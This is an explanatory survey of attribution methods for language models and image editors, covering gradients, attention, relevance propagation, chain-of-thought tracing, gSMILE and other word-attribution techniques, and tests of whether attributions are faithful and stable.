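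The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline removed "snowy" but kept "winter", f would be 1 along the whole path and both words would score zero. Language models have no obvious neutral input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, and takes 20 steps along the path. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses the average of all tokens in the model's reasoning and takes five steps. In both cases, the intermediate points are blends that match no real word, so the gradients there may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary text.

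The extra computation may not be worth it. In the second study, integrated gradients did only marginally better than the plain gradient at finding the important steps in solutions to maths problems. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds information about how the gradient changes, but takes more time and memory and is less efficient on long texts.

### Attention weights

Attention in a language model uses the same kind of weighted sum as cross-attention in an image editor, but each position draws on earlier positions in the text. Adding up these weights over all layers and attention heads (sets of weights that work in parallel) gives a score for every earlier token with almost no extra computation.

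An attention weight is the fraction of a vector that the model copies, so the size of the contribution also depends on the vector's length. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. In later layers, the vector at "snowy" also contains information from the words before it, so attention to that position may reflect those words as well as "snowy" itself.

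Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that attention weights often didn't match gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that alternative weights don't make the model's own weights irrelevant. The papers disagree partly about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Both studied small recurrent classifiers, an older design, so neither settles the matter for current models.

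*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method that uses deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head. Weighting the heads this way works about as well as methods that need many deletions for every explanation, whereas simply averaging the heads is unreliable.

### Passing the score backwards

Relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, until it reaches the prompt. If part of the network with relevance R adds up the terms wᵢxᵢ, a simple rule gives input i

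Rᵢ = R · wᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their values, so with terms of 3 and 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2. Transformers complicate this because attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the prompt. AttnLRP (2024) adds rules for such operations.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the log probability of a fixed response changes when the prompt tokens of interest are replaced with the end-of-sequence token. It then divides up this change in one backward pass, using the actual change in each operation rather than the gradient at a single point.

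Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between the two runs, while the number it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. Their product rises by 1, from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average, which assigns 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the weight and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to the number. These credits add up to exactly 1, whereas gradients at the original prompt would give 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4.

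On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best among seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how fast the response becomes improbable. This test somewhat favours DeltaTrace, because it replaces the removed tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses. In four tests that required following chains of variable assignments, DeltaTrace's top-ranked tokens included 88% of the relevant ones on average, compared with 79% for AttnLRP. AttnLRP was ahead by one question out of 48 on HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several passages.

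### Why this word and not another

A plain score shows what made a word likely, which may not be what a user wants to know. Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig applied to language models in 2022, explains why the model preferred one word to another. It replaces the score of a single word with the difference between the two words' logits, or raw scores:

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂)

The equation holds because both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax, which cancels. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In this invented example, the scores are signed contributions to each logit:

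| Prompt word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| cabinet | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 |

The plain score for "are" highlights "cabinet" because a verb is likely to follow it, but "cabinet" makes "is" likely too. The contrastive score highlights "keys", which makes the verb plural.

The result depends on the alternative chosen. With "were" as the alternative, "keys" would matter much less, since both verbs are plural. A long answer may have no single natural alternative.

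### Paths through internal features

Attribution graphs try to show what the model did with a word, which none of these scores do. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build these graphs by training a more readable substitute for part of each layer. The substitute is made of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its edges show how strongly each node affects later ones. The researchers then remove weak nodes and edges until a person can read the graph.

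A companion paper examined a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A word score might highlight "Dallas" and "capital". The graph also includes an intermediate step, in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which then help to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this step by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

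A graph can be wrong in more ways than a list of word scores. The substitute doesn't exactly reproduce the layers it replaces, and researchers label the features by interpretation, so the labels may be wrong. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

Other researchers use the same term for graphs without such features. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), each node is the vector at one token position in one layer. Walker and Ewetz's graphs link pieces of text and address a problem with long outputs.

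### Influence through the model's own text

A reasoning model may read "three boxes of four apples", write "so there are 12 apples", and then answer "12". If an attribution method holds that reasoning fixed when it scores the answer, the numbers in the prompt seem to matter little, because the model can copy 12 from its own text. The prompt affects the answer mainly through the reasoning, and the method measures only the small direct effect.

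Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the total attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores included 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

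Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, scores how much each sentence influenced every later one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If A is the table of these scores, the total influence over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an answer gets 0.1 of its influence from prompt sentence P, 0.2 from prompt sentence Q and 0.7 from a reasoning step, and that step gets 0.9 from P and 0.1 from Q. Judged by direct influence, Q matters twice as much as P. With the indirect path, P scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and Q scores 0.27.

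Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five existing scoring methods and tested the combinations on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Adding CAGE improved all 80 results in their main removal tests, by an average of 11% on two sets of tasks and 16% on maths problems. In a separate test of whether the scores covered all the relevant sentences of a maths problem, CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

The rescaling loses information. Suppose a prompt sentence helps an answer by weakening a reasoning step that makes the answer less likely. Both links are negative, so CAGE drops them and the sentence gets no credit for this effect. The prompt's scores also always add up to 1, even if a reasoning step came mainly from what the model learned in training.

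FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, makes such tracing faster. It scores the answer first, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for another round that traces those tokens further back. It treats a whole stretch of output as one target. The contribution of source token j to all target positions i is

Σᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

so the costly vector vⱼ has to be computed only once, however long the stretch is. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods, and better results after a single extra round. They acknowledge that the scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the output, not its causal effect.

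One or two rounds may still miss evidence that spreads over many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the influence along all paths in models that reason about images, using a formula similar to CAGE's. In one example, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

DeltaTrace scores the whole response, so a prompt word gets credit for the reasoning it made more likely. But it counts every reasoning token equally, including those in dead ends that had no effect on the answer.

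### What would the model have written instead?

All of these methods explain one fixed piece of reasoning. With a different prompt, the model might have reasoned differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the two effects by looking at hints, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. If f(prompt, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, the usual definitions are

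direct effect = f(hint, reasoning without hint) − f(no hint, reasoning without hint)

indirect effect = f(no hint, reasoning with hint) − f(no hint, reasoning without hint)

"Reasoning with hint" means reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the three probabilities were 0.30, 0.55 and 0.20, the direct effect would be 0.10 and the indirect effect 0.35. In the experiments, the hint had an indirect effect even when the reasoning never mentioned it, so searching the reasoning for the hint would not have revealed the effect. Part of the effect came from making other answers less likely.

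Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also had models rewrite their reasoning from different points. Sentences that made a plan or reversed an earlier step typically had the most influence on what followed. This method captures changes in the text that an analysis of fixed reasoning would miss, but it requires generating many new outputs.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation. It removes one sentence or step at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and measures how the log probability of every later step changes. A linear fit turns these changes into scores. On the GSM8K maths problems, its rankings were up to 15 to 30% better than those of a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model. But like leave-one-out deletion, it can give too little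 credit to a result that the reasoning states twice. A version that also removes random pairs can partly correct this, with twice the computation.

### Cost and access

The table compares the work needed to explain one output score.

| Method | Access needed | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | One forward and one backward pass per step (5 to 20 steps in the studies above) |
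| DeltaTrace | Weights | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| AttriCoT | Log probabilities of a supplied text | About one forward pass per sentence or step |
| Leave-one-out, comparing written answers | Text only | One new answer per unit, plus the original |

Methods that use the model's weights usually need less computation for long prompts, because the amount doesn't grow with the number of units to score. They lose that advantage if they have to explain each generated token separately. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for an output of 5,000 tokens. In a comparison on 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and one round of FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds.

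Gradients, attention weights, relevance propagation and feature graphs are unavailable for a model offered only through an interface. AttriCoT works without access to the model's weights, but it requires the full reasoning, not just a summary, and a service that reports log probabilities for text the user supplies.

Perturbation methods that compare written answers still work, even when the user can't see the model's reasoning. If the model reasons afresh for each altered prompt, the change in its answer includes the prompt's indirect effect through that reasoning. Repeating the reasoning takes more computation, and random differences between runs add noise.

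Text can also be traced backwards step by step without access to the model's internals. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations in which a model uses tools over many turns. Tracing turn by turn with a scorer that only compares the meaning of texts raised the share of correct sources found from 58.5% to 80.7% on one dataset and from 39.8% to 76.5% on another. Such a scorer finds earlier text that resembles the output, whether or not the model relied on it. Running a gradient method on an open model in place of a commercial one has a similar weakness, because the scores are computed on the open model and may not apply to the commercial one.

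## Which words of an editing instruction caused the edit

When the output is an image, an attribution can show where a word had its effect or how much the whole edit depended on it. In "put a blue hat on the cat", the word "hat" should affect a small area, but the edit should still depend heavily on it.

### Where a word acts

Cross-attention, the step that links words to places in an image, determines where a word affects the image. In 2022, Hertz and colleagues used it for editing in their Prompt-to-Prompt method. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the method as modifying the attention maps so that the layout stays the same while the text changes.

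Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned the same weights into one map per word. Stable Diffusion 2.0, the image generator they studied, computes a weight for each word at each position, and does so again in every layer, attention head and denoising step. The layers work at different resolutions, so DAAM enlarges all the grids to the size of the image and adds them up. If F is an enlarged grid for word k, then

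Dₖ(x, y) = Σ Fₖ(x, y), summed over heads, layers and steps

DAAM keeps the pixels where Dₖ is at least a set fraction, such as 40%, of its maximum for that word, which gives a region with a clear edge.

To check the maps, Tang and colleagues outlined by hand the objects in 100 images generated from real captions. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. The average score was 61% for DAAM, 21% for a mask over the whole image and 72% for CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects. Human raters found the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives roughly "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

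These tests show that the map for "dog" falls on the dog, but not that the word caused the dog to appear. The maps also give little information about how important each word was. Because the cut-off depends on each word's own maximum, a word that received hardly any attention can get as clear a region as one that received a lot.

Some words don't correspond to a single region of the image. Tang and colleagues found that the model's attention to adjectives spread far beyond the objects they described. When they fixed the layout and changed only the adjective, the whole image changed. Prompts that named two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, tended to produce only one of them.

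Adding up all the attention maps may also hide useful detail. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) observes that different attention heads respond to different concepts, and combines heads selectively. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* compares the maps step by step and examines where two words compete for the same area.

### How much a word matters

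Tang and colleagues considered altering the prompt instead, but in their pilot experiments even minor changes gave very different images. This is less of a problem with an image-editing model, because the source image determines much of the output.

*Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) applies the perturbation method that Dehghani's thesis calls gSMILE to image editors. The method gives the editor the same photograph each time but removes different words from the instruction. DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, turns each result into a vector. As with text, gSMILE then fits word scores to the distances from the original output. If dropping "snowing" always moved the result by 0.4 and dropping any other word changed nothing, the score for "snowing" would have a magnitude of 0.4 and the other words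 would score 0.

The preprint calls the distance a Wasserstein distance, but the printed formula compares the two vectors number by number, so it is an ordinary distance between vectors. A Wasserstein distance between the two lists of numbers would ignore their order, so it would treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as identical.

Dehghani took the test scenarios from a framework for testing self-driving cars. Some instructions changed the weather (rain, snow, fog, sun, wind or cloud), the time of day, or people's age, gender or skin colour. Others changed objects, for example by replacing a black car with a white one. The three editors were InstructPix2Pix, Img2Img-Turbo, which edits in a single denoising step, and Diffusers-Inpaint, which redraws part of an image.

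| Measure | InstructPix2Pix | Img2Img-Turbo | Diffusers-Inpaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ten instructions on one image | 78% | 79% | 66% |
| Accuracy, one instruction on ten images | 96% | 83% | 77% |
| AUROC, ten instructions on one image | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| AUROC, one instruction on ten images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Stability (Jaccard index) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Consistency (standard deviation of word scores) | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
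| Fidelity (R²) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

Dehghani marked the keywords in each instruction and checked whether gSMILE identified them. AUROC is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. It is more informative here than plain accuracy because calling every word unimportant can produce high accuracy. The figures for ten images are consistent with a seven-word instruction containing one keyword, where that approach would be right 86% of the time, higher than the result for Img2Img-Turbo.

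gSMILE did no better than guessing on Diffusers-Inpaint, but the cause may be the editor, which Dehghani reports performed poorly. If the instruction has little effect on the edit, its keywords shouldn't score highly.

**Stability.** Dehghani added "###" to the end of each instruction and compared the results using the Jaccard index, the share of items that two sets have in common. Three very different editors all scored 0.85, which is odd. This may be because the sets included "###" itself. A six-word instruction would then score 6/7, or 0.86, whatever the editor did.

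**Consistency.** This is how much the word scores varied when Dehghani repeated the whole procedure. InstructPix2Pix, the most accurate editor overall, varied most. (The thesis gives Diffusers-Inpaint a variance of 0.0776 and a standard deviation of 0.0060. Since 0.0776 squared is 0.0060, the two are evidently swapped, and the table corrects this.)

**Fidelity.** R² is the share of the variation in distances that the linear fit accounts for. The table gives the values for 64 altered instructions. For InstructPix2Pix, R² was 0.78 with 32 altered instructions and 0.51 with 256. A version of R² that corrects for fewer points being easier to fit also fell, from 0.71 to 0.50. Adding up separate word effects therefore accounted for only about half of the variation in the largest test. In another test of the same editor, with 30 altered instructions, R² was 0.95, so the figure depends heavily on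 the set-up.

### "Transform the weather to make it snowing"

Dehghani ran this instruction on ten photographs and plotted each word's weights. "Snowing" had the most influence by a clear margin, because InstructPix2Pix still produced snow when the instruction was cut to "to make snowing", but not when it became "weather to" or "Transform the to it". In a plot of the image vectors, only the results with "snowing" formed a group near the original edit.

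This is believable, but the case is easy because "snowing" is the only word that names the desired change. An instruction to turn an elderly man into a boy while keeping his facial features would be a harder test, since several words matter and the request to keep his features limits how the edit can change him.

In a further experiment, Dehghani expressed the key idea as a noun, an adjective or a gerund ("-ing" form), or in a phrase with "make" or "must". Across ten images, nouns and adjectives gave more consistent results than gerunds or phrases with "make" or "must". Dehghani concludes that the model responds more predictably to plain descriptions.

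The plots seem to show how the key word's LIME score varied, not how the images did. An editor could produce equally good snow from two phrasings even if the scores shifted from one word to another. Changing the grammatical form also tends to change the rest of the sentence, as in "make it snowy" and "the weather must be snowy", so the difference can't be attributed to grammar alone.

### Changing one concept at a time

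Deleting words leaves fragments that no user would type. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing concepts instead of deleting words. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept and adjusts the rest of the prompt to fit. For example, in a prompt about a man and his son, replacing the man with a woman also changes "his" to "her".

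The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the concepts in a prompt, along with some that the prompt leaves open, such as the time of day.
2. It proposes edits and rewrites the prompt accordingly.
3. The model under study responds to the new prompt, and an automatic rater checks whether its behaviour changed in the intended way.
4. A language model summarises the results as a "constitution", a plain-language list of strategies that work and strategies that don't.
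5. A language model uses the list to predict the effects of edits, and its mistakes guide the next version of the list.

Kalibhat and colleagues tested three image generators on captions of everyday scenes, aiming to make the images match their prompts less well. The table shows how often the list correctly predicted an edit's effect and how often a series of up to four edits reached the goal.

| Generator | Correct predictions, first and final list | Success without and with the list |
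|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 82% → 92% | 84% → 97% |
| DALL-E 3 | 80% → 91% | 71% → 87% |
| GPT-Image 1 | 82% → 91% | 91% → 99% |

The lists differed between generators. For Imagen 4, effective strategies included adding prominent unrelated objects and giving the scene a conflicting setting. DALL-E 3 had trouble with conflicting constraints and unlikely combinations, while simple colour changes rarely mattered. For GPT-Image 1, the recommended strategies were removing the main subject, the object of a verb or the words that relate two subjects. Kalibhat and colleagues infer that GPT-Image 1 concentrates on grammatical structure and Imagen 4 on the coherence of the whole scene.

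A simpler explanation for GPT-Image 1 is that the rater may have compared the image with the original caption. Removing the main subject would then lower the score however well the generator followed the new prompt. According to the list, these removals work because the image departs from the original prompt's intention.

The success rates without the list are also hard to interpret. The researchers made three images per prompt and scored each prompt by its worst image. A generator that got 20% of its images wrong regardless of the prompt would fail on 49% of prompts, and 93% of four-edit series would include at least one failure. The scoring can't easily explain the improvement with the list, since both conditions used it. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the rater was reliable, so some of the strategies may exploit weaknesses in the rater.

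Unlike gSMILE, this method looks for patterns across many prompts. It can warn users that conflicting settings tend to cause problems, but it doesn't measure how much each word in a prompt contributed to a particular image.

### Charting a series of prompts

People who work with image generators already change a few words at a time and look at the result. *PrompTHis* (Guo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) charts the history of these changes. Each image is a point, and similar images lie close together. Lines between the images show which words the user added, removed or moved.

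When two prompts differ in several words, the system estimates which one mattered by first dividing the credit equally, then shifting it towards words that often separate the same two groups of images. Suppose the prompts for one pair of images differ only by "white", and those for another pair from the same two groups differ by "white" and "besides a computer". "White" gets 1 from the first pair and 0.5 from the second, for a total of 1.5, while "besides a computer" gets 0.5. The system then divides the second pair's credit in that ratio, giving "white" 0.75 and "besides a computer" 0.25.

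Guo and colleagues call a word dominant when adding it changes the style or content of the images far more than the small change in the prompt would suggest. For example, adding "monet" to "a pig in the sky" moved the images into a separate group of impressionist paintings, one of which no longer contained a pig. Other additions, such as a phrase that gave a woman's skin a texture of leaves, only refined the image.

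The credit a word gets depends on what the user happened to try, so it can mislead. For example, Guo and colleagues suggest that "vacation" led the model to draw a Christmas tree because the two often occur together, but some of the prompts for those images also asked for a Christmas tree.

In a test, 11 postgraduate students were 97% accurate at naming the words that separated two groups of images and 78% accurate at describing what a given word did. Some noticed a word's most obvious effect but missed that its effect differed in other prompts.

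### Effects these methods don't separate

A word's effect can depend on the words around it. Suppose that "heavy snow" covers 80% of a street, "snow" alone covers 30% and "heavy" alone adds nothing. A linear fit that weights every version of the instruction equally still gives "heavy" 25 points and "snow" 55. Attention maps can show that two words act on the same area, but not how their effects combine. Kalibhat and colleagues apply several edits in a row, but they build their list from the effects of single edits.

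The source image also affects the word scores, but gSMILE keeps it fixed, so the scores describe one instruction on one photograph. If the photograph already shows a street deep in snow, "snowing" might score close to zero. The other methods were developed on generators that take only text. Running the editor with an empty instruction would show what it changes by default, and repeating the deletions on many photographs would show how much the scores depend on the image.

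The random seed is the third influence. With a fixed seed, the scores apply to only one starting pattern of noise. PrompTHis marks prompts whose images fall into different groups, yet it still attributes the differences between images to words. gSMILE needed about 20 minutes to explain one InstructPix2Pix edit using 60 altered instructions, so repeating the analysis with ten seeds would take more than three hours.

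## Testing whether an attribution is right

A heat map over a prompt looks equally convincing whether or not the highlighted words drove the output. Researchers therefore test attributions for several properties:

- **Faithfulness** is whether the scores reflect what really drove the model's output.
- **Plausibility** is whether the scores match what people expect.
- **Stability** is whether the scores stay similar when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter.
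- **Fidelity** is how closely a surrogate model, such as the linear fit in LIME, reproduces the outputs of the model it imitates. (Some researchers also use the word for faithfulness.)

Suppose a model rates a film review as negative because the review mentions a particular actor. A faithful attribution highlights the actor's name. An attribution that highlights "dull" and "overlong" would look better to most readers, but it would hide the model's faulty reliance on the name.

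### Deleting the top words, or keeping only those words

The most common tests of faithfulness remove words and measure the effect. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, give the two standard formulas. If m(x) is the probability of the model's answer to text x, and r is the set of words with the highest scores, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

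sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should make the model's original output less likely, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to produce it. Researchers usually average each measure over several sizes of r, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

The earlier snow example shows why testing only one number of top-ranked words is not enough. Either "snowy" or "winter" is enough to make the model describe snow, and an attribution might correctly rank these two words at the top. Deleting only "snowy" gives a comprehensiveness of 0, as if the word were irrelevant, while keeping only "snowy" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. Comprehensiveness rises to 1 only when both words are deleted.

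Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran deletion tests on models that write summaries and answers, removing up to 20% of the tokens. They compared C-LIME, their version of LIME, with PartitionSHAP, a method based on Shapley values. C-LIME scored higher, by 14.7 to 10.7 with a small model on one set of news articles, but only by 31.7 to 30.7 with a larger model on another. In the tests they plotted, C-LIME led for at least the first 10% of tokens, but the curves could cross after that, so which method scores higher can depend on how many tokens are removed. An attribution also tended to score best when the test used the same measure of output change that was used to produce it.

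C-LIME and L-SHAP tied at 14.7 on the first set of articles with the small model. In the earlier survey of practitioners, which used summaries from the same model, significantly more people judged C-LIME to be the more faithful method, but such ratings measure plausibility.

Zaman and Belinkov point out a more basic problem, which is that the answer may change because the shortened text is strange, not because it lacks important information. Deleting the same number of random words provides a partial check, since the text left over is strange too. If deleting the top-ranked words changes the answer much more, strangeness alone is a less likely explanation. The check is only partial because removing a verb may garble a sentence more than removing an adverb.

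### Random weights and planted cues

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the attribution again. This erases what the model learned, so the scores should change. If they don't, they reflect the prompt or the method instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test for image classifiers, and some popular methods failed it. Passing proves little, since a method that assigns scores at random would pass too. The test also requires access to the weights, so it can't be used on commercial models whose weights are private.

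Researchers can test an attribution method against a known right answer by planting a cue in the prompt that should determine the output. They confirm that the output changes when the cue is removed, then check whether the method identifies the cue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with instructions hidden in documents, and ContextCite nearly always ranked those instructions first. Such a result shows that a method can find one strong cause, but not that it can divide credit correctly among many ordinary words that each have a small effect.

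Recent benchmarks on generative models often use tasks where researchers know which parts of the prompt are relevant. In the variable-assignment tasks that Liang and colleagues used in 2026, a model can hardly reach the answer without following the chain of assignments, so the relevant tokens are a good guide to what the model used. The maths problems in Walker and Ewetz's 2025 test are a weaker guide, because a model that memorised a problem in training might answer it without using every sentence that a solution needs. A faithful attribution would then score lower.

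### gSMILE and the author's keywords

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tests the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1, which are now several generations old. The researchers labelled the words in ten prompts as either keywords or unimportant. They made 64 altered versions of each prompt and compared gSMILE's scores with the labels. The AUROC, the chance that a keyword scores higher than an unimportant word, was 0.84 for the GPT and Llama models and 0.88 for Claude.

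One of the prompts was "What is the meaning of life?", with "meaning" and "life" as the keywords. Pairing each keyword with each of the four other words makes eight pairs, so scoring the keyword higher in seven of them gives an AUROC of 0.88. But a program that gives low scores to common words such as "what", "is" and "of" would get all eight right without running a language model. The labels record what a person considers important, so this mainly tests plausibility.

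The paper also proposes a measure of faithfulness, which is the correlation between the three models' AUROC and their published benchmark accuracy (about 70%, 69% and 79%). The correlation is 0.994, but with only three points it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.07). Two of the models have the same AUROC and nearly the same accuracy, so the result shows little more than that Claude 2.1 was higher on both.

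More data wouldn't fix this measure, because an attribution can correctly describe an inaccurate model. If a poor model relies on irrelevant words, a faithful attribution should highlight those words, so its AUROC against sensible keywords would be low.

### Three asterisks

To test stability, Dehghani added "\*\*\*" to the end of each of the ten prompts and compared the sets of words that gSMILE identified as important before and after. The average Jaccard index, the share of words in either set that appear in both, was 0.62 for GPT, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. If the two sets are the same size, this trivial addition replaced about 23% of the important words for GPT and 39% for Claude.

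Chance alone produces some overlap. Two random sets of three words from a six-word prompt have an average Jaccard index of 0.37, not far below the results for Llama and Claude.

The index is missing for two runs of exactly the same prompt, but a related test suggests that it would differ between models. Dehghani repeated the whole analysis of "What is the meaning of life?" ten times, and the standard deviation of the word scores was 0.005 for GPT, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. Randomness may therefore explain part of the instability in Claude and Llama, but probably little of it in GPT.

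This affects what a user can conclude from comparing two heat maps. When Dehghani asked GPT-3.5 for the meaning of life from men's and from women's perspectives, gSMILE tended to give "women" more weight than "men", which she interprets as a sign of possible bias. Because three asterisks can change so much, a neutral rewording of the same prompt would have been a useful comparison, as it was in the MedQA experiment on patients' gender.

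The gSMILE paper concludes that the method is more stable than LIME and BayLIME. Its stability table, however, contains results only for gSMILE.

### Why the fit gets worse with more data

The fidelity results for GPT on the same six-word question are harder to explain. Weighted R² is the share of variation in output distances that the linear fit accounts for, with more weight on prompts close to the original. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others, because weighted R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variation.

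| Altered prompts | Weighted R² | Adjusted R² | Weighted squared error | Variation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

When the number of altered prompts rose from 32 to 256, R² also fell for the other two models, from 0.71 to 0.24 for Llama and from 0.72 to 0.27 for Claude.

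Overfitting is the obvious suspect. With few data points, six word scores can match random variation that has nothing to do with the words. Adjusted R² corrects for this with the formula

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (J − 1) / (J − 6 − 1)

where J is the number of altered prompts. With 32 prompts, this lowers R² only from 0.71 to 0.64, far short of the fall to 0.43.

But the formula may correct too little, because it counts all 32 prompts equally, while gSMILE gives much less weight to prompts that differ a lot from the original. If the 32 weighted prompts were equivalent to only about 13 equally weighted ones, the adjusted value would be 0.42, nearly the same as with 128 or 256 prompts. Overfitting could then explain most of the drop after all. Knowing the actual weights would show whether this is the case.

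The larger samples also contain repeats, because the prompt has only 64 combinations of kept and dropped words. If the model's output varies for the same fragment, no set of word scores can predict the variation. This limits how high R² can be, though a small sample may not show the limit.

Neither explanation accounts for the last column. As the number of prompts rose from 32 to 256, the squared error fell by 70%, so the surrogate's predictions became more accurate in absolute terms. R² fell anyway because the variation to explain shrank by 85%. Drawing more often from the same 64 combinations shouldn't shrink that variation so consistently. Something else may have differed between the runs, such as the scaling of the distances, the width of the weighting function or the number of prompts that passed the significance test.

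Word scores can rank the words correctly and still predict the output poorly, which gives a low R². Suppose the output stays the same only if three particular words are all present, and changes by a fixed amount if any of them is missing. The best linear fit, with all combinations weighted equally, correctly gives the three words equal scores and every other word zero. Its R² is only 0.43 because adding up separate effects can't represent a rule that needs all three words.

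The drop weakens the case for gSMILE's main design choice. Dehghani chose the Wasserstein distance for both prompts and outputs because it gave an R² of 0.71 in a small sample, compared with 0.32 to 0.53 for other combinations of distances. With 256 prompts, the R² for this choice fell within the range of those alternatives. The comparison between combinations is also uneven, because changing the output distance changes what the surrogate has to predict.

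A better test of fidelity would fit the scores on half of the 64 combinations and use them to predict the results for the other half. It would need no model calls beyond those 64.

The gSMILE paper acknowledges that removing a single word can change the output much more than it changes the prompt's meaning, and that broken prompts can lead the model to invent facts, which adds noise to the scores. It leaves causal checks of its attributions to future work.

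### Translations instead of deletions

Zaman and Belinkov avoid unnatural text by testing attributions on translations. They used two multilingual classifiers, mBERT and XLM-R, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute word scores for an English example and for its translation into Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French.
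2. Match the words of the two versions automatically, for example "8pm" with the German "20 Uhr".
3. Add up the scores of the foreign words that match each English word.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the English scores.

They reason that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs. The table shows average correlations for some of the methods they tested. Several methods score each number in a word's vector, and the researchers combined those scores by averaging them or by taking the length of the vector of scores.

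| Method | Correlation between translations |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, length | 0.72 |
| Layer activation, length | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.61 |
| Gradient saliency, length | 0.57 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.19 |
| Deleting parts of the text | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.04 |

Choosing between length and average matters more than most choices of attribution method. Gradient times input ranks first with one and nearly last with the other.

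The test measures consistency, which is not enough for faithfulness. Layer activation, which ranked second, scores words by the activity inside the network, regardless of which answer the researcher wants to explain. Its results were therefore identical whether Zaman and Belinkov asked about the top answer or the model's error. It can hardly explain why the model chose one answer over another, yet it ranked above nearly every method designed to do so.

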